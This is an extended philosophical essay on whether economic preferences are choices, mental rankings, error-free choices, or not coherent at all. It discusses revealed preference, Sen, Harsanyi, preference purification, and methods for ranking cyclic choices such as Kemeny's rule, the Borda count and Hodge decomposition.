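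Beck thinks that appealing to a person's beliefs also means appealing to their motives. Sam believed many things about the paste, for example that it was green, that it was on the left of the table and that it was avocado. Thoma's rule counts only the beliefs that would make a difference to what he chose. The obvious explanation for why some beliefs make a difference and others don't is that Sam cares about flavour and not about the layout of the table, so picking out the relevant beliefs means picking out what motivates him. Other philosophers already recommend describing options by the features that a person's preferences track, and Beck argues that Thoma's rule would require exactly the same information.

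Thoma could reply that whether Sam would still eat the paste if he believed it was wasabi is a question about his beliefs and choices, which an economist can answer without saying why the belief matters. If both rules require the same information, Beck has shown only that Thoma's rule has no special advantage, not that it fails.

A more serious difficulty is how to find out what Sam believes. He would take the same spoonful if he liked avocado and thought he was eating it, or if he liked wasabi and knew what it was. Beck notes that one can infer beliefs from behaviour only if one already knows the preferences. Asking Sam what he believes would go beyond choice data. Economists modelling shopping usually assume that buyers know what they are buying, but that assumption is false of Sam. Thoma could say that economists may leave it to others to work out what people believe, but those others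 would still need to know what Sam wants, in the ordinary mental sense of wanting.

### Whether a choice can explain itself

Economists regularly cite preferences as causes of choices. But if preferring a vegetarian dish is the same thing as choosing it, then saying that a man chose the dish because he preferred it means that he chose it because he chose it, and events don't cause themselves.

Vredenburgh thinks this objection rests on a mistake about what an explanation is. In her view, we explain a choice by fitting it into a wider pattern. This idea comes from unificationism, which holds that we explain more when a few patterns cover many cases. A preference for coffee then explains one purchase by placing it alongside hundreds of others. The explanation isn't circular, because the pattern is not the same thing as any one purchase in it.

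This is a kind of explanation, but it doesn't give a cause, which people often want. A passenger who learns that the 8.15 train has been late every Monday this year can see that today's delay fits a pattern, but can still sensibly ask what is delaying the train. Beck concentrates on versions of the defence that try to supply a cause while still treating preferences and choices as identical.

One of these relies on the idea that one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Economists commonly assume that someone who prefers coffee to tea will also prefer a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads to one that gives her tea on heads, with nothing on tails in either case. A behaviourist might say that her choice of coffee causes her choice of the coffee toss. Beck asks us to imagine changing what she does in the first choice, perhaps by guiding her hand to the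 tea, while leaving everything else about her alone. She would presumably still choose the coffee toss, because whatever draws her to coffee would still be there. To change both choices, we would have to change what produces them, which the mental view calls her preference.

A behaviourist could object that someone whose hand is guided hasn't made a choice. But if changing a person's choice also requires changing whatever in her normally leads to it, the behaviourist's position is hard to distinguish from the view that preferences are mental.

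Another version treats a preference as a fact of the form "in these circumstances, she chooses this". Beck accepts that changing the circumstances can change the choice, but asks what the circumstances include. In another of Guala's examples, two neighbours both refuse to give money for a Christmas fair. One expects that nobody else will give, and is sorry that the fair won't happen. The other hates Christmas fairs and would refuse whatever anyone else did. To distinguish them, the behaviourist has to count their expectations among the circumstances, which brings back the psychology the behavioural view was supposed to avoid. The first neighbour's regret is also evidence that he would give if others did. This makes sense if the regret and the refusal both come from what he wants. A behaviourist could learn from experience that regret predicts giving, but would have had no reason to expect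 it beforehand.

Vredenburgh (2024), in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, has since offered a more limited causal defence. She argues that behavioural preferences explain well when many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, when one cannot separate the person's own preferences from the environment that produces the behaviour, or when the environment is itself an important cause. These conditions may well hold for much of what economists study, such as how crowds of shoppers respond to prices. Her defence is less helpful with the two neighbours, who live in the same street but want different things.

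### Outcomes that nobody chooses between

People also have preferences about things they will never get to choose. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, mention preferring one season to another and having views about what to do if one became emperor of Rome. Their more important example is a game.

Suppose that Ana and Ben have agreed to meet but forgot to say where, and neither can phone the other. Each can go to the café or the park. Both would most like to meet at the café and next most like to meet at the park, and they think the two ways of missing each other are equally bad. If Ana knows where Ben is going, her going there too reveals that she prefers meeting him to missing him. But she never chooses between meeting at the café and meeting at the park, because she decides only where she goes herself. Her choices in the game therefore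 don't reveal which meeting she prefers, yet Rubinstein and Salant point out that we rely on that preference, and on Ben's, when we say that meeting at the café would be better for both of them.

Hausman considers this a decisive objection, because an economist cannot even describe a game without saying how the players rank its outcomes. Elections raise the same problem. A voter chooses how to fill in her ballot because of who she wants to win, but she does not choose the winner. Her past votes help predict how she will vote between two new candidates only if we can infer from them something about the policies and people she favours.

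The usual reply is that preferences include what someone would choose. Ana would pick the café if she could decide for both of them. Without these hypothetical choices, the behavioural view can imply that someone prefers each of two things to the other. Suppose a man counts as preferring toast to bran flakes if he never takes the flakes when toast is available. If he has never faced that choice, he meets this condition and also the one for preferring flakes to toast.

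Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is not a choice. If it is true now that the man would take the toast, this is because he is disposed to take it if he comes to believe that both are available. Many dispositions, such as sugar's disposition to dissolve, involve no mind, but Hausman says that a disposition to choose that depends on a belief simply is a preference in the mental sense. Guala takes a position in between, identifying preferences with belief-dependent dispositions, but he accepts that committees, other animals and robots can have them. Hausman has accepted the point and now restricts his own account to human preferences.

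Imagining that the person has the choice can also change what she is choosing. A voter may want a candidate to win but be horrified by the idea of appointing him herself. Her refusal to appoint him would not show that she wants him to lose. An economist could try to correct for this by asking what she would choose if she didn't mind making the choice, but would then be relying on a distinction between what she wants to happen and what she is willing to do.

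### Duty and fear

The arguments so far concern what an observer can learn from choices. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, was more concerned with why people make them. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, say his argument rests on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about someone's torture makes you ill and you try to stop it, you are acting from sympathy, because your own welfare is involved. You are acting from commitment if you feel no worse but try to stop it because you think torture is wrong. Someone who acts from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for her.

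Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and he takes the large apple. The first boy protests that this is unfair, but says he would have taken the small one himself. The second boy asks why he is complaining, since he has the small one. The second boy is right if the first would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because the first boy would then have been happier with it. But if the first boy would have taken it out of good manners, he would have been giving up an apple he wanted. In both cases a record of his choice would show small over large. Peacock treats choice against one's own preference as central to Sen's idea of commitment, and reports that the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan doubts whether the apples illustrate it.

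Sen concluded that economists use a single ranking for too many purposes. They use it to describe what a person chooses, what is good for him and what he thinks he should do. Sen writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

A strict behaviourist can accept most of this. Sen shows that choices are a poor guide to welfare, but someone who defines preferences as patterns in choices need not claim that satisfying them makes people better off. Hausman, who treats preferences as mental rankings, also resists Sen's conclusion. He notes that a person can prefer that one party control the Senate while knowing that it will make no difference to her own life, so preferring something does not require expecting to benefit from it. The boy's total ranking includes manners as well as duty, and he ranks the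 small apple first.

The drawback is that "preference" no longer distinguishes the apple the boy wanted from the one he thought he ought to take. Hausman himself says that his concept is useful for predicting choices but poor for understanding how people deliberate. Anyone who wants to know whether the boy has a grievance needs Sen's distinction.

The economist Timur Kuran makes a similar point about fear. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), he considers a man who joins a riot against the government. The man's choice shows, trivially, that he would rather riot than not, but it does not show that he wants a change of government, since he may only have thought it dangerous to stay out of the riot. Thoma could describe his options as rioting in safety and staying at home in danger, and his choice would then fit a preference for safety. That description is reasonable, but it leaves out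 his opinion of the government. He cannot decide whether the government falls, so his opinion is another preference between outcomes that he never chooses between. If staying at home became safe, that preference would matter a great deal to whether he rioted.

### Orderly choices from a different ranking

Rubinstein and Salant argue that consistent choices can be just as misleading as the café customer's inconsistent ones. They describe a person who has a clear idea of what would make him happy, and whose happiness we could even measure, but who always chooses the option that makes him least happy. He may have some mental fault, or be following a rule of thumb that has nothing to do with what he wants. His choices meet every condition of consistency, so an economist could find a utility function that he maximises, but it would rank the options in the opposite order to his desires.

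The extreme version is hard to accept, because if everything this person did and said fitted the reversed ranking, there would be no clear reason to think the device measured what he wanted. A milder case doesn't need the device. A manager with two job applications in an alphabetical pile chooses the candidate on top without reading either file. An observer would conclude from her choice that she thought candidate A better than candidate B, but she had no opinion about either.

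Defenders of the mental view cannot all describe the first case in the same way. For Rubinstein and Salant, the ranking expresses a person's desires and well-being, and his choices can depart from it completely. On Hausman's account, preferences determine choices, so either the reversed ranking is the person's real one or the economist's idealisation does not apply to him. Dietrich and List identify preferences by their role in motivating action, and it is doubtful that a ranking he always acts against has that role.

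The same disagreement arises over cycles. Rubinstein and Salant discuss a traveller who first rules out any hotel if another on her list has both more stars and a lower price, and then chooses from the rest by some further rule. Suppose there are three hotels and her further rule is to choose the one closest to the beach.

| Hotel | Stars | Price | Distance from beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 4 | 120 | 200 m |
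| Bay | 3 | 80 | 300 m |
| Cliff | 2 | 90 | 100 m |

She chooses Arcade over Bay because it is closer to the beach, and Cliff over Arcade for the same reason. But she chooses Bay over Cliff because Bay has more stars and costs less. Her choices form a cycle, although neither of her two rules does. If her preference is the ranking by distance, it is orderly, and the rule about stars and prices sometimes overrides it. If her preference has to include everything that influences her choice, as Hausman requires, then her total ranking of these hotels is a cycle, in her mind as well as in her bookings.

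### Whims as part of the ranking

The choice between a narrow ranking and a total one also arises when someone acts on a whim. Suppose the café customer bought juice on Wednesday on impulse, and that she had no false beliefs and could have had coffee. On Hausman's account, anything else that influenced her choice did so through her preferences, so at that moment she preferred juice. He accepts this kind of consequence, saying that parts of a person's total ranking may rest on mere whim and that the ranking may collapse when she thinks about it more carefully. The customer's preferences therefore either form a loop or changed during the week, as the behavioural view also implied.

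A defender of the mental view can say instead that coffee was her favourite all along, but only if the ranking excludes the impulse. It might be a ranking of what she enjoys, or of what she would endorse after a moment's thought. But the impulse was also in her mind and helped cause her choice, so the defender can't exclude it as something outside the mind or irrelevant to the choice. The opponent in the 2009 exchange blamed the belief in cyclic preferences on equating preference with choice. Someone can deny that the two are the same, as Hausman does, and still have no way to tell which of the woman's impulses are part of her preferences.

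## The view that preference is what a person would choose without error

On the third view, the café customer's corrected preference is what she would choose if she made no error, so it excludes any impulse she would act on only in error. This definition doesn't determine what she prefers until someone states what counts as an error, and defenders of the view have proposed several standards.

The best evidence for this view is the everyday experience of catching oneself in a mistake. Suppose a customer asks for juice and, before the waiter has turned away, says that she meant tea. It would be wrong for the waiter to bring juice anyway because she had chosen it, since the purpose of taking her order is to find out what she wants. Anyone who holds that a choice always matches a preference has to say that the customer is mistaken about what she prefers.

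### Loops that come from the questions

In the 2009 exchange, the sceptic's opponent argued that people give incoherent answers because the questions leave out most of what matters and because people make mistakes in answering them. Either problem can lead someone with a coherent ranking to give answers that form a loop, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Suppose a woman would rank three flats with Ash Street first, Birch Street second and Cedar Street third if she knew everything about them. A letting agent asks her to choose between them two at a time, without naming the streets. For Ash and Birch he mentions only the rent, and she picks Ash, which is cheaper. For Birch and Cedar he mentions only the noise, and she picks Birch, which is quieter. For Ash and Cedar he mentions only the kitchens, and she picks Cedar, which has the bigger one. Her choices form a loop, although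 each was sensible given what he had told her.

Slips alone can also produce a loop. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, and answers each question about a pair wrongly with probability e, independently of the others. Her answers form a loop if she slips only on A and C, with probability e(1 − e)², or only on the other two pairs, with probability e²(1 − e). The total is e(1 − e). If she slips one time in ten, she produces a loop about 9 per cent of the time. If she slips half the time, she produces one a quarter of the time, like the customer who tosses a coin.

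A loop in someone's answers does not prove that her preferences contain a loop. But her answers would be just as contradictory if she had no coherent preferences at all, and the argument is no reason to think she has any. The opponent also held that the questions that matter are ones nobody could physically ask or answer, and that we shouldn't settle for answers to cruder questions just because we can't state these precisely. On this view, the accidents of an actual conversation don't affect what a person prefers, but no conversation could ever show a claim about her preferences to be false.

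### Manifest and true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a standard for judging error in 1977. A person's manifest preferences are the ones his behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions that hinder rational choice at the time. His true preferences are the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

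Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted to know which preferences society should try to satisfy. He held that the final test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants. This seems to imply that nobody can want what is bad for him. Harsanyi answered that an irrational want conflicts with the person's own preferences at some deeper level, so an observer can criticise it without bringing in any other standard. He thought that sadism and envy might well remain after people's mistakes were corrected, so he needed a separate rule to exclude them from what society should promote.

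Fifteen years later, Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gave the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A would work best, but Ron thinks B would and asks for it. Hausman would say that Ron prefers B, because a person ranks the options as he understands them. Harsanyi calls this a mistaken preference. Ron's informed preference is for A, because he would want it if he knew the medical facts.

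Harsanyi's harder case is a drug addict who concludes, after careful thought, that he would be better off without the drug, but who can seldom resist it. If he seems serious, for example because he has sought medical help, Harsanyi counts breaking the habit as his real preference. If he had concluded, after equally careful thought, that he should keep taking the drug, Harsanyi would have counted that as his real preference. Some patients in great pain would keep taking it, but Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly.

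Harsanyi also excludes preferences he calls spurious, such as those of people who compulsively wash their hands or who have talked themselves into a fashionable taste. This is sensible, but a lack of information or care doesn't explain the exclusion, since a compulsive hand-washer may know every relevant fact about germs. Harsanyi says the washing is contrary to the person's true preferences, which is plausible but relies on the idea of true preferences that Harsanyi set out to define.

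The customer's juice raises the same difficulty. On Wednesday she had no false beliefs about the juice, and she may have been calm. If she would still have taken it with all the facts and ten minutes to think, Harsanyi's test doesn't change her choice, and the loop remains. Some whims don't depend on ignorance, bad reasoning or an unsuitable state of mind, and the test removes only those that do.

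### The fully informed self

Philosophers have used similar conditions to say what is good for a person, which is a slightly different question from what she prefers. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) illustrates the appeal of these conditions with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. Theorists who think a person's good depends on her desires therefore turn to the desires she would have if she knew the facts.

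The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts, and her rational desires are the ones that survive or result from this process. Loeb (1995) objects that such theories describe what information would cause someone to desire, although their appeal came from the thought that informed desires are better. A woman who vividly pictured every restaurant kitchen in town might never eat out again, either because she had learned something important about restaurants or because the pictures had disgusted her.

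Knowing a great deal can also make a person's tastes useless as a guide for someone who knows less. If the café customer had tasted every coffee in the world, she would probably find the café's coffee dull and ask for water. That is no reason for the actual customer, who enjoys the coffee, to do the same. Peter Railton, another American philosopher, avoids this problem by defining a person's good as what a fully informed and error-free version of her would want her to want in her actual situation. The customer who had tasted every coffee could order water for herself and still recommend the coffee to the actual customer.

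But the customer may have no reason to listen to this adviser. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the common idea that we could judge our options well if we had enough information about all of them at once. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, one of Rosati's two objections starts from the requirement that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Someone who had learned what it is like to live each of her possible lives might have acquired a new character in the process, and her advice would then be like that of a very well-informed stranger.

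In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) concludes that the approach is unworkable. He argues, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations these accounts remove help shape our capacity to value things as we do. A woman who has always lived in one village may love it partly because she has never felt at home anywhere else. A version of her who vividly remembered a hundred other lives would know this about her, but might be unable to value the village as she does, and so might misjudge how much it matters to her.

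Rosati also objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, and so can't help someone who is asking what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting a person's ideals among her motives, so that an adviser who starts from those motives takes the ideals into account. This helps if the person would keep her ideals once fully informed, which Rosati's other argument puts in doubt.

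Neither objection has much force in Ron's case, because he needs to learn only one fact about a medicine, and learning it would not change who he is. The more a person would have to learn to correct her choice, the weaker the case that the corrected choice reflects her own preferences. Ranking complete world histories would require the most learning.

### Latent preferences

Behavioural economists usually use a less demanding standard than full information. They study choices that change with features of the situation that don't appear to affect the person's interests. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the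 choosers. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day.

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that a benevolent planner should steer people towards what would make them better off "as judged by themselves". They mean roughly what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Other economists call the preferences behind such choices "latent", and Hausman calls the attempt to recover them "preference purification".

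Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker worked out a detailed method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor believes that people should maximise expected utility, but the answers don't fit that theory. The economists first fit prospect theory to the answers. In prospect theory, a person weights an outcome of probability p by another number, w(p), and gives extra weight to losses. They then replace w(p) with p, remove the extra weight on losses, and keep the utility function.

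Suppose the patient said that eight years of good health for certain would be just as good as a gamble with an even chance of twenty years or immediate death. If we set the utility of death at 0 and take her answer at face value, u(8) is half of u(20). But if her other answers suggest that she gives a probability of one half a weight of only 0.4, then u(8) is 0.4 × u(20). At its actual probability, the gamble is worth 0.5 × u(20), so the doctor should choose it for her over the eight years, even though she called them equal.

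Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, ask where the patient's mistake was. The survey told her the probability was one half, and she would have said so if asked. She chose as if she held a false belief, but she did not hold one. She would have made a mistake if she had been trying to calculate expected utilities and had used the wrong numbers, but hardly anyone chooses like that.

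Infante and colleagues don't object to the doctor using the method, since she has to decide somehow. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign a single home to a job seeker with two addresses, and can do so without claiming to have discovered where he really lives. They call this regularising the data. The doctor may do the same with the patient's answers, provided she doesn't claim the result was in the patient's mind.

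### The agent inside the shell

Infante and colleagues object more generally that purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, but the shell gives it poor information, makes errors in its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. No economist believes this literally, but Infante and colleagues think the method only makes sense if people have some such capacity for coherent judgement, and they know of no psychological theory that supports it. Psychologists can explain why a prominent display sells more cake by describing how attention affects the weight people give to taste and health, and calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to this explanation.

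A defender might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists call System 2, and the shell with the fast, automatic thinking they call System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later and mostly helps when System 1 runs into difficulty. There is no particular reason to expect System 2 could rank everything by itself.

Their best argument does not depend on the details of psychology. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control, so by Sunstein and Thaler's standard his choice reveals Joe's latent preference. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. But these facts don't settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and no accepted principle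 of reasoning guarantees that he can work it out. If he can't, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choice may therefore depend on the display as much as Joe's does.

If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent the missing part, and it is hard to see how his invention could already have been latent in Joe. The argument does not show that nobody ever has latent preferences. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they choose an energy tariff even though a rival sells exactly the same energy for less. Those tariffs can be ranked by price without relying on anyone's judgement, and there is no comparable ranking for cake and fruit.

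Defenders of correction can answer with the example of the statistician Leonard Savage, who caught himself breaking his own rules. Savage considered a choice between gambles 1 and 2, and another between gambles 3 and 4. He was first inclined to take 1 and 4, but no one who maximises expected utility could strictly prefer both. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
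|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so he decided to ignore them. Both pairs then reduce to the same choice between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the certain sum, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

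This is a very clear example of someone recognising an inconsistency in his own preferences, and experimenters have since tested whether other people revise their choices in the same way. But the rewriting showed Savage only that he had to give up at least one of his inclinations. He chose which one by consulting a third inclination, about the certain sum, in which he happened to have more confidence. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they doubt that a different sequence of reflections would have had to lead him to the same preferences. If Savage had trusted his liking for gamble 4 most, he could have become just as consistent by switching from 1 to 2.

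### Replies on behalf of correction

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. He thinks an impulse that moves someone is already part of her preferences, and that purifying them only gives economists better evidence about her welfare. He denies that purifying preferences requires an inner agent. Suppose Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance, goes on occasional sugar binges, and deeply regrets them. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to show that Joe would prefer fruit to cake if he were free of error.

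Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, fill in the story differently. Their Joe cares about health but also about small pleasures, and he thinks a good life has room for spontaneity. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. In both situations he considers the same things but gives them different weights. Asking him which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

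Regret is still better evidence than this suggests when a person regrets only one of two options. If someone regrets every binge, in the cafeteria and at home, and never regrets going without, we have good reason to call the binges mistakes. Hausman's Joe may be like that, but the reply shows that many people are not.

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, thinks the two sides use different ideas of rationality. Infante and colleagues look for a mental process that would produce rational preferences, while Beck asks only whether a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how she formed them. He defines her purified preferences as the ones she would have if her attitudes fit together but otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual ones. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and knows that he can choose it, but intends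 to take the cake. His attitudes would fit together if he intended to take the fruit instead, and this doesn't require an agent inside him to have already made that choice.

Joe would be equally consistent if he kept the cake and gave up on his health, which is also a single change. Beck points out that this change would probably conflict with Joe's other attitudes, but accepts that several consistent versions of a person may be equally close to her. He proposes to break such ties with general knowledge about welfare, for example that health is usually good for people.

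This works for an economist who wants to know what would benefit Joe. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what Joe prefers, because the fact that health is usually good for people is not a fact about Joe's preferences. Beck's definition also has a problem in the café example. If the customer's preferences form a loop, reversing any one of the three gives a consistent ranking. The three possible rankings put coffee, tea and juice first respectively, and each differs from her actual preferences by one reversal. We are unlikely to be able to pick the right one from what we know about human welfare.

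### Wanting to be consistent

Beck assumes that people accept the standards of consistency by which he corrects them. A later essay from the online community that hosted the 2009 exchange treats this acceptance as a matter of degree. It describes consistency as one of the things people want, and says they want more of it in some parts of their lives than in others. Their preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences, therefore determine which of their choices are mistakes.

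One of its examples is a person whose favourite film depends on his mood. He doesn't want to have the same favourite every day, so an observer who averaged out his moods would remove something he values. But he would like more control over his moods, and would happily lose the worst of them. His behaviour alone would not reveal any of this. Similarly, someone who keeps travelling from San Jose to Berkeley, on to San Francisco and back to San Jose could be wasting money on taxis because she has circular preferences, or she could live in Berkeley, work in San Francisco and like to spend her weekends in San Jose. There are proofs that choices alone can't identify which choices are errors.

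The essay also warns that correcting a person's preferences can go wrong in more than one way. Suppose someone wants a certain amount of company each week, so she seeks people out on some days and avoids them on others. An observer could call this inconsistent and correct it to always wanting company or never wanting it, but applying that policy everywhere would leave her with almost no preferences. He could instead accept the weekly amount as something she really wants, which seems reasonable here, but if he did so with every pattern he found, each bias and mood swing would become a true preference. Or he could decide that she really wants a feeling of connection, and that company is only a means to it. Television or a drug that produced the feeling would then do just as well, and most people would not accept that as a correct account of why they see their friends.

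Meta-preferences give a better answer about Wednesday's juice than Harsanyi's test does. The juice was a mistake if the customer wishes she had kept to coffee, but not if she likes being someone who sometimes orders on impulse. But her wishes about herself can change with her mood, as Joe's did between the cafeteria and the mirror. If she is proud of her spontaneity on Wednesday and embarrassed by it on Thursday, an observer has two standards of error and needs some further reason to choose between them.

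## The view that people have no single coherent preference

An observer may find no further reason to choose between the customer's two standards of error. On the fourth view, this is normal. Its defenders accept that people want things and that someone can like coffee better than tea. But they doubt that a person's likings add up to one ranking, or that any one way of turning them into a ranking is better justified than the others.

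An observer has to alter the looped and incomplete graph that the sceptic described in 2009 to get a ranking from it. The dispute is about whether one of the possible alterations is correct.

### Three ways to break a loop

Beck's search for the nearest consistent preferences left the café customer with three candidates, one for each arrow that an observer could reverse.

| Reversed arrow | Ranking |
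|---|---|
| Coffee to tea | Tea, juice, coffee |
| Tea to juice | Juice, coffee, tea |
| Juice to coffee | Coffee, tea, juice |

The other three possible orders would each require two reversals. Each drink comes first in one of the three candidates and last in another.

A cleverer rule can't do better if it uses only the arrows. Suppose we called coffee "tea", tea "juice" and juice "coffee". The diagram would look the same, so the rule would have to give the same answer. But every ranking of the three drinks changes with the labels except a three-way tie, which overrules all three of her choices. Alphabetical order would break the loop, but it has nothing to do with what she prefers.

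Missing comparisons add more candidate rankings. Suppose the café starts to sell milk, which she has never compared with anything. Milk could go in any of four places in each of the three rankings, which makes twelve possible rankings, and her arrows give no reason to favour any one of them.

### Counting choices

A defender of coherent preferences will want more information than the arrows contain. Suppose we watch the customer for years and find that she takes coffee over tea 60 per cent of the time, tea over juice 90 per cent, and juice over coffee 55 per cent, and that these frequencies are stable. Her majority choices still form a loop, but some arrows are now stronger than others.

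One sensible rule is to pick the ranking that overrides the fewest choices. A ranking that puts coffee above tea overrides the 40 choices in every hundred in which she took tea. With a hundred choices from each pair, the totals are:

| Ranking | Coffee or tea | Tea or juice | Juice or coffee | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | 40 | 10 | 55 | 105 |
| Tea, juice, coffee | 60 | 10 | 45 | 115 |
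| Tea, coffee, juice | 60 | 10 | 55 | 125 |
| Juice, coffee, tea | 40 | 90 | 45 | 175 |
| Coffee, juice, tea | 40 | 90 | 55 | 185 |
| Juice, tea, coffee | 60 | 90 | 45 | 195 |

The rule gives coffee, tea, juice. It breaks the loop at its weakest arrow.

Another sensible rule is to rank the drinks by how often she takes them on average. Coffee averages 52.5 per cent, because she takes it 60 per cent of the time against tea and 45 per cent against juice. Tea averages 65 per cent and juice 32.5, so this rule ranks tea first, coffee second and juice third. That order is not one of the three that a single reversal would produce.

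The rules rank coffee and tea differently, although she takes coffee more often when she has to choose between them. The second rule puts tea first because she takes it over juice so often. Her choices about juice can also change how the first rule ranks coffee and tea, so the objection that juice is irrelevant to which of them she prefers would apply to both rules. If she took juice over coffee 65 per cent of the time instead of 55, the ranking with the fewest overrides would be tea, juice, coffee, which puts tea above coffee even though none of her choices between the two had changed.

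Voting theorists call the first rule Kemeny's rule and the second the Borda count. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) favours a generalisation of the Borda count, partly because a computer can find the answer easily, whereas Kemeny's rule becomes intractable when there are many options. That is a good reason for a company to use the method to rank thousands of films, but it has no bearing on which drink the customer prefers.

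A better way to choose between the rules would be to ask how she makes mistakes. If she had a fixed ranking and made mistakes equally often on every pair, the ranking with the fewest overrides would be the most likely to have produced her record, because each extra override requires another mistake. The average rule gives the best estimate under other assumptions, such as normally distributed mistakes in how strongly she favours one drink over another.

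Neither theory can be true of this customer. Both imply that she would take the drink she ranks higher in any pair more than half the time, so her majority choices would follow her ranking and could not form a loop. If she does have a fixed ranking, she must choose against it more than half the time on at least one pair, and the frequencies alone are not enough to tell which. If it is juice and coffee, her ranking is coffee, tea, juice. If it is coffee and tea, her ranking is tea, juice, coffee. Evidence from outside the record might help, such as evidence that the waiter urges customers to order juice whenever the tea has run out.

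With more options, the rules can disagree completely. Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, studied three methods that people use in practice: the average rule, a rule that gives more credit for beating options that themselves do well, and a rule that minimizes the largest single discrepancy. Tran proved that for any two of these methods and any two rankings of four or more options, even exact opposites, some set of comparisons leads the first method to one ranking and the second method to the other. The theorem does not imply that this happens often, and the methods agree whenever the comparisons are fully consistent. But anyone who defines a person's real ranking as the one that the standard method recovers has to specify which method they mean.

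### The linear part and the cyclic part

One way to treat the customer's record looks less arbitrary than any of these. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, build on a theorem that any set of comparisons can be divided in exactly one way into a linear part, which fits a ranking, and a cyclic part, which forms loops.

To apply it to the customer, take the margin by which each majority exceeds 50 per cent. Coffee beats tea by 10 points, tea beats juice by 40, and juice beats coffee by 5. If each drink had a score, and each margin were the difference between two scores, the margins would add up to nothing round the loop. Writing c, t and j for the scores,

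(c − t) + (t − j) + (j − c) = 0.

Hers add up to 55. The cyclic part takes up this surplus in three equal shares, and the linear part is what remains.

| Comparison | Margin | Linear part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee over tea | 10 | −8⅓ | 18⅓ |
| Tea over juice | 40 | 21⅔ | 18⅓ |
| Juice over coffee | 5 | −13⅓ | 18⅓ |

The linear part corresponds to scores of 10 for tea, 1⅔ for coffee and −11⅔ for juice. The cyclic part gives no drink a net gain, because each drink beats one of the others by 18⅓ and loses to the other by the same amount. Only one division into linear and cyclic parts meets this condition.

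A record can have a cyclic part without containing a loop. In an example based on Singh and Davidov's, the first option beats the second by 2, the second beats the third by 2, and the first beats the third by only 1. The options can still be ranked, but if the margins were differences between scores, the first would beat the third by 4. As the cyclic part grows relative to the linear part, the first option's margin over the third shrinks to zero, and a loop appears only when the third option begins to beat the first.

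Being able to divide the margins into a linear part and a cyclic part doesn't show that the linear part is the person's preference and the cyclic part is noise, because every possible set of margins can be divided this way. Even margins filled in at random have a linear part, which would almost always rank the drinks. In the customer's case, the linear part gives the same order as the average rule (tea, coffee, juice), which contradicts two of her three majority choices. Treating the cyclic part as noise would discard all the support for her preferring coffee to tea.

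Although the theorem guarantees a single division for each set of margins, the result also depends on how we measure the margins. If we record only which drink wins each pair, and count every win as 1, the customer's record is purely cyclic, so the linear part is zero and the drinks tie.

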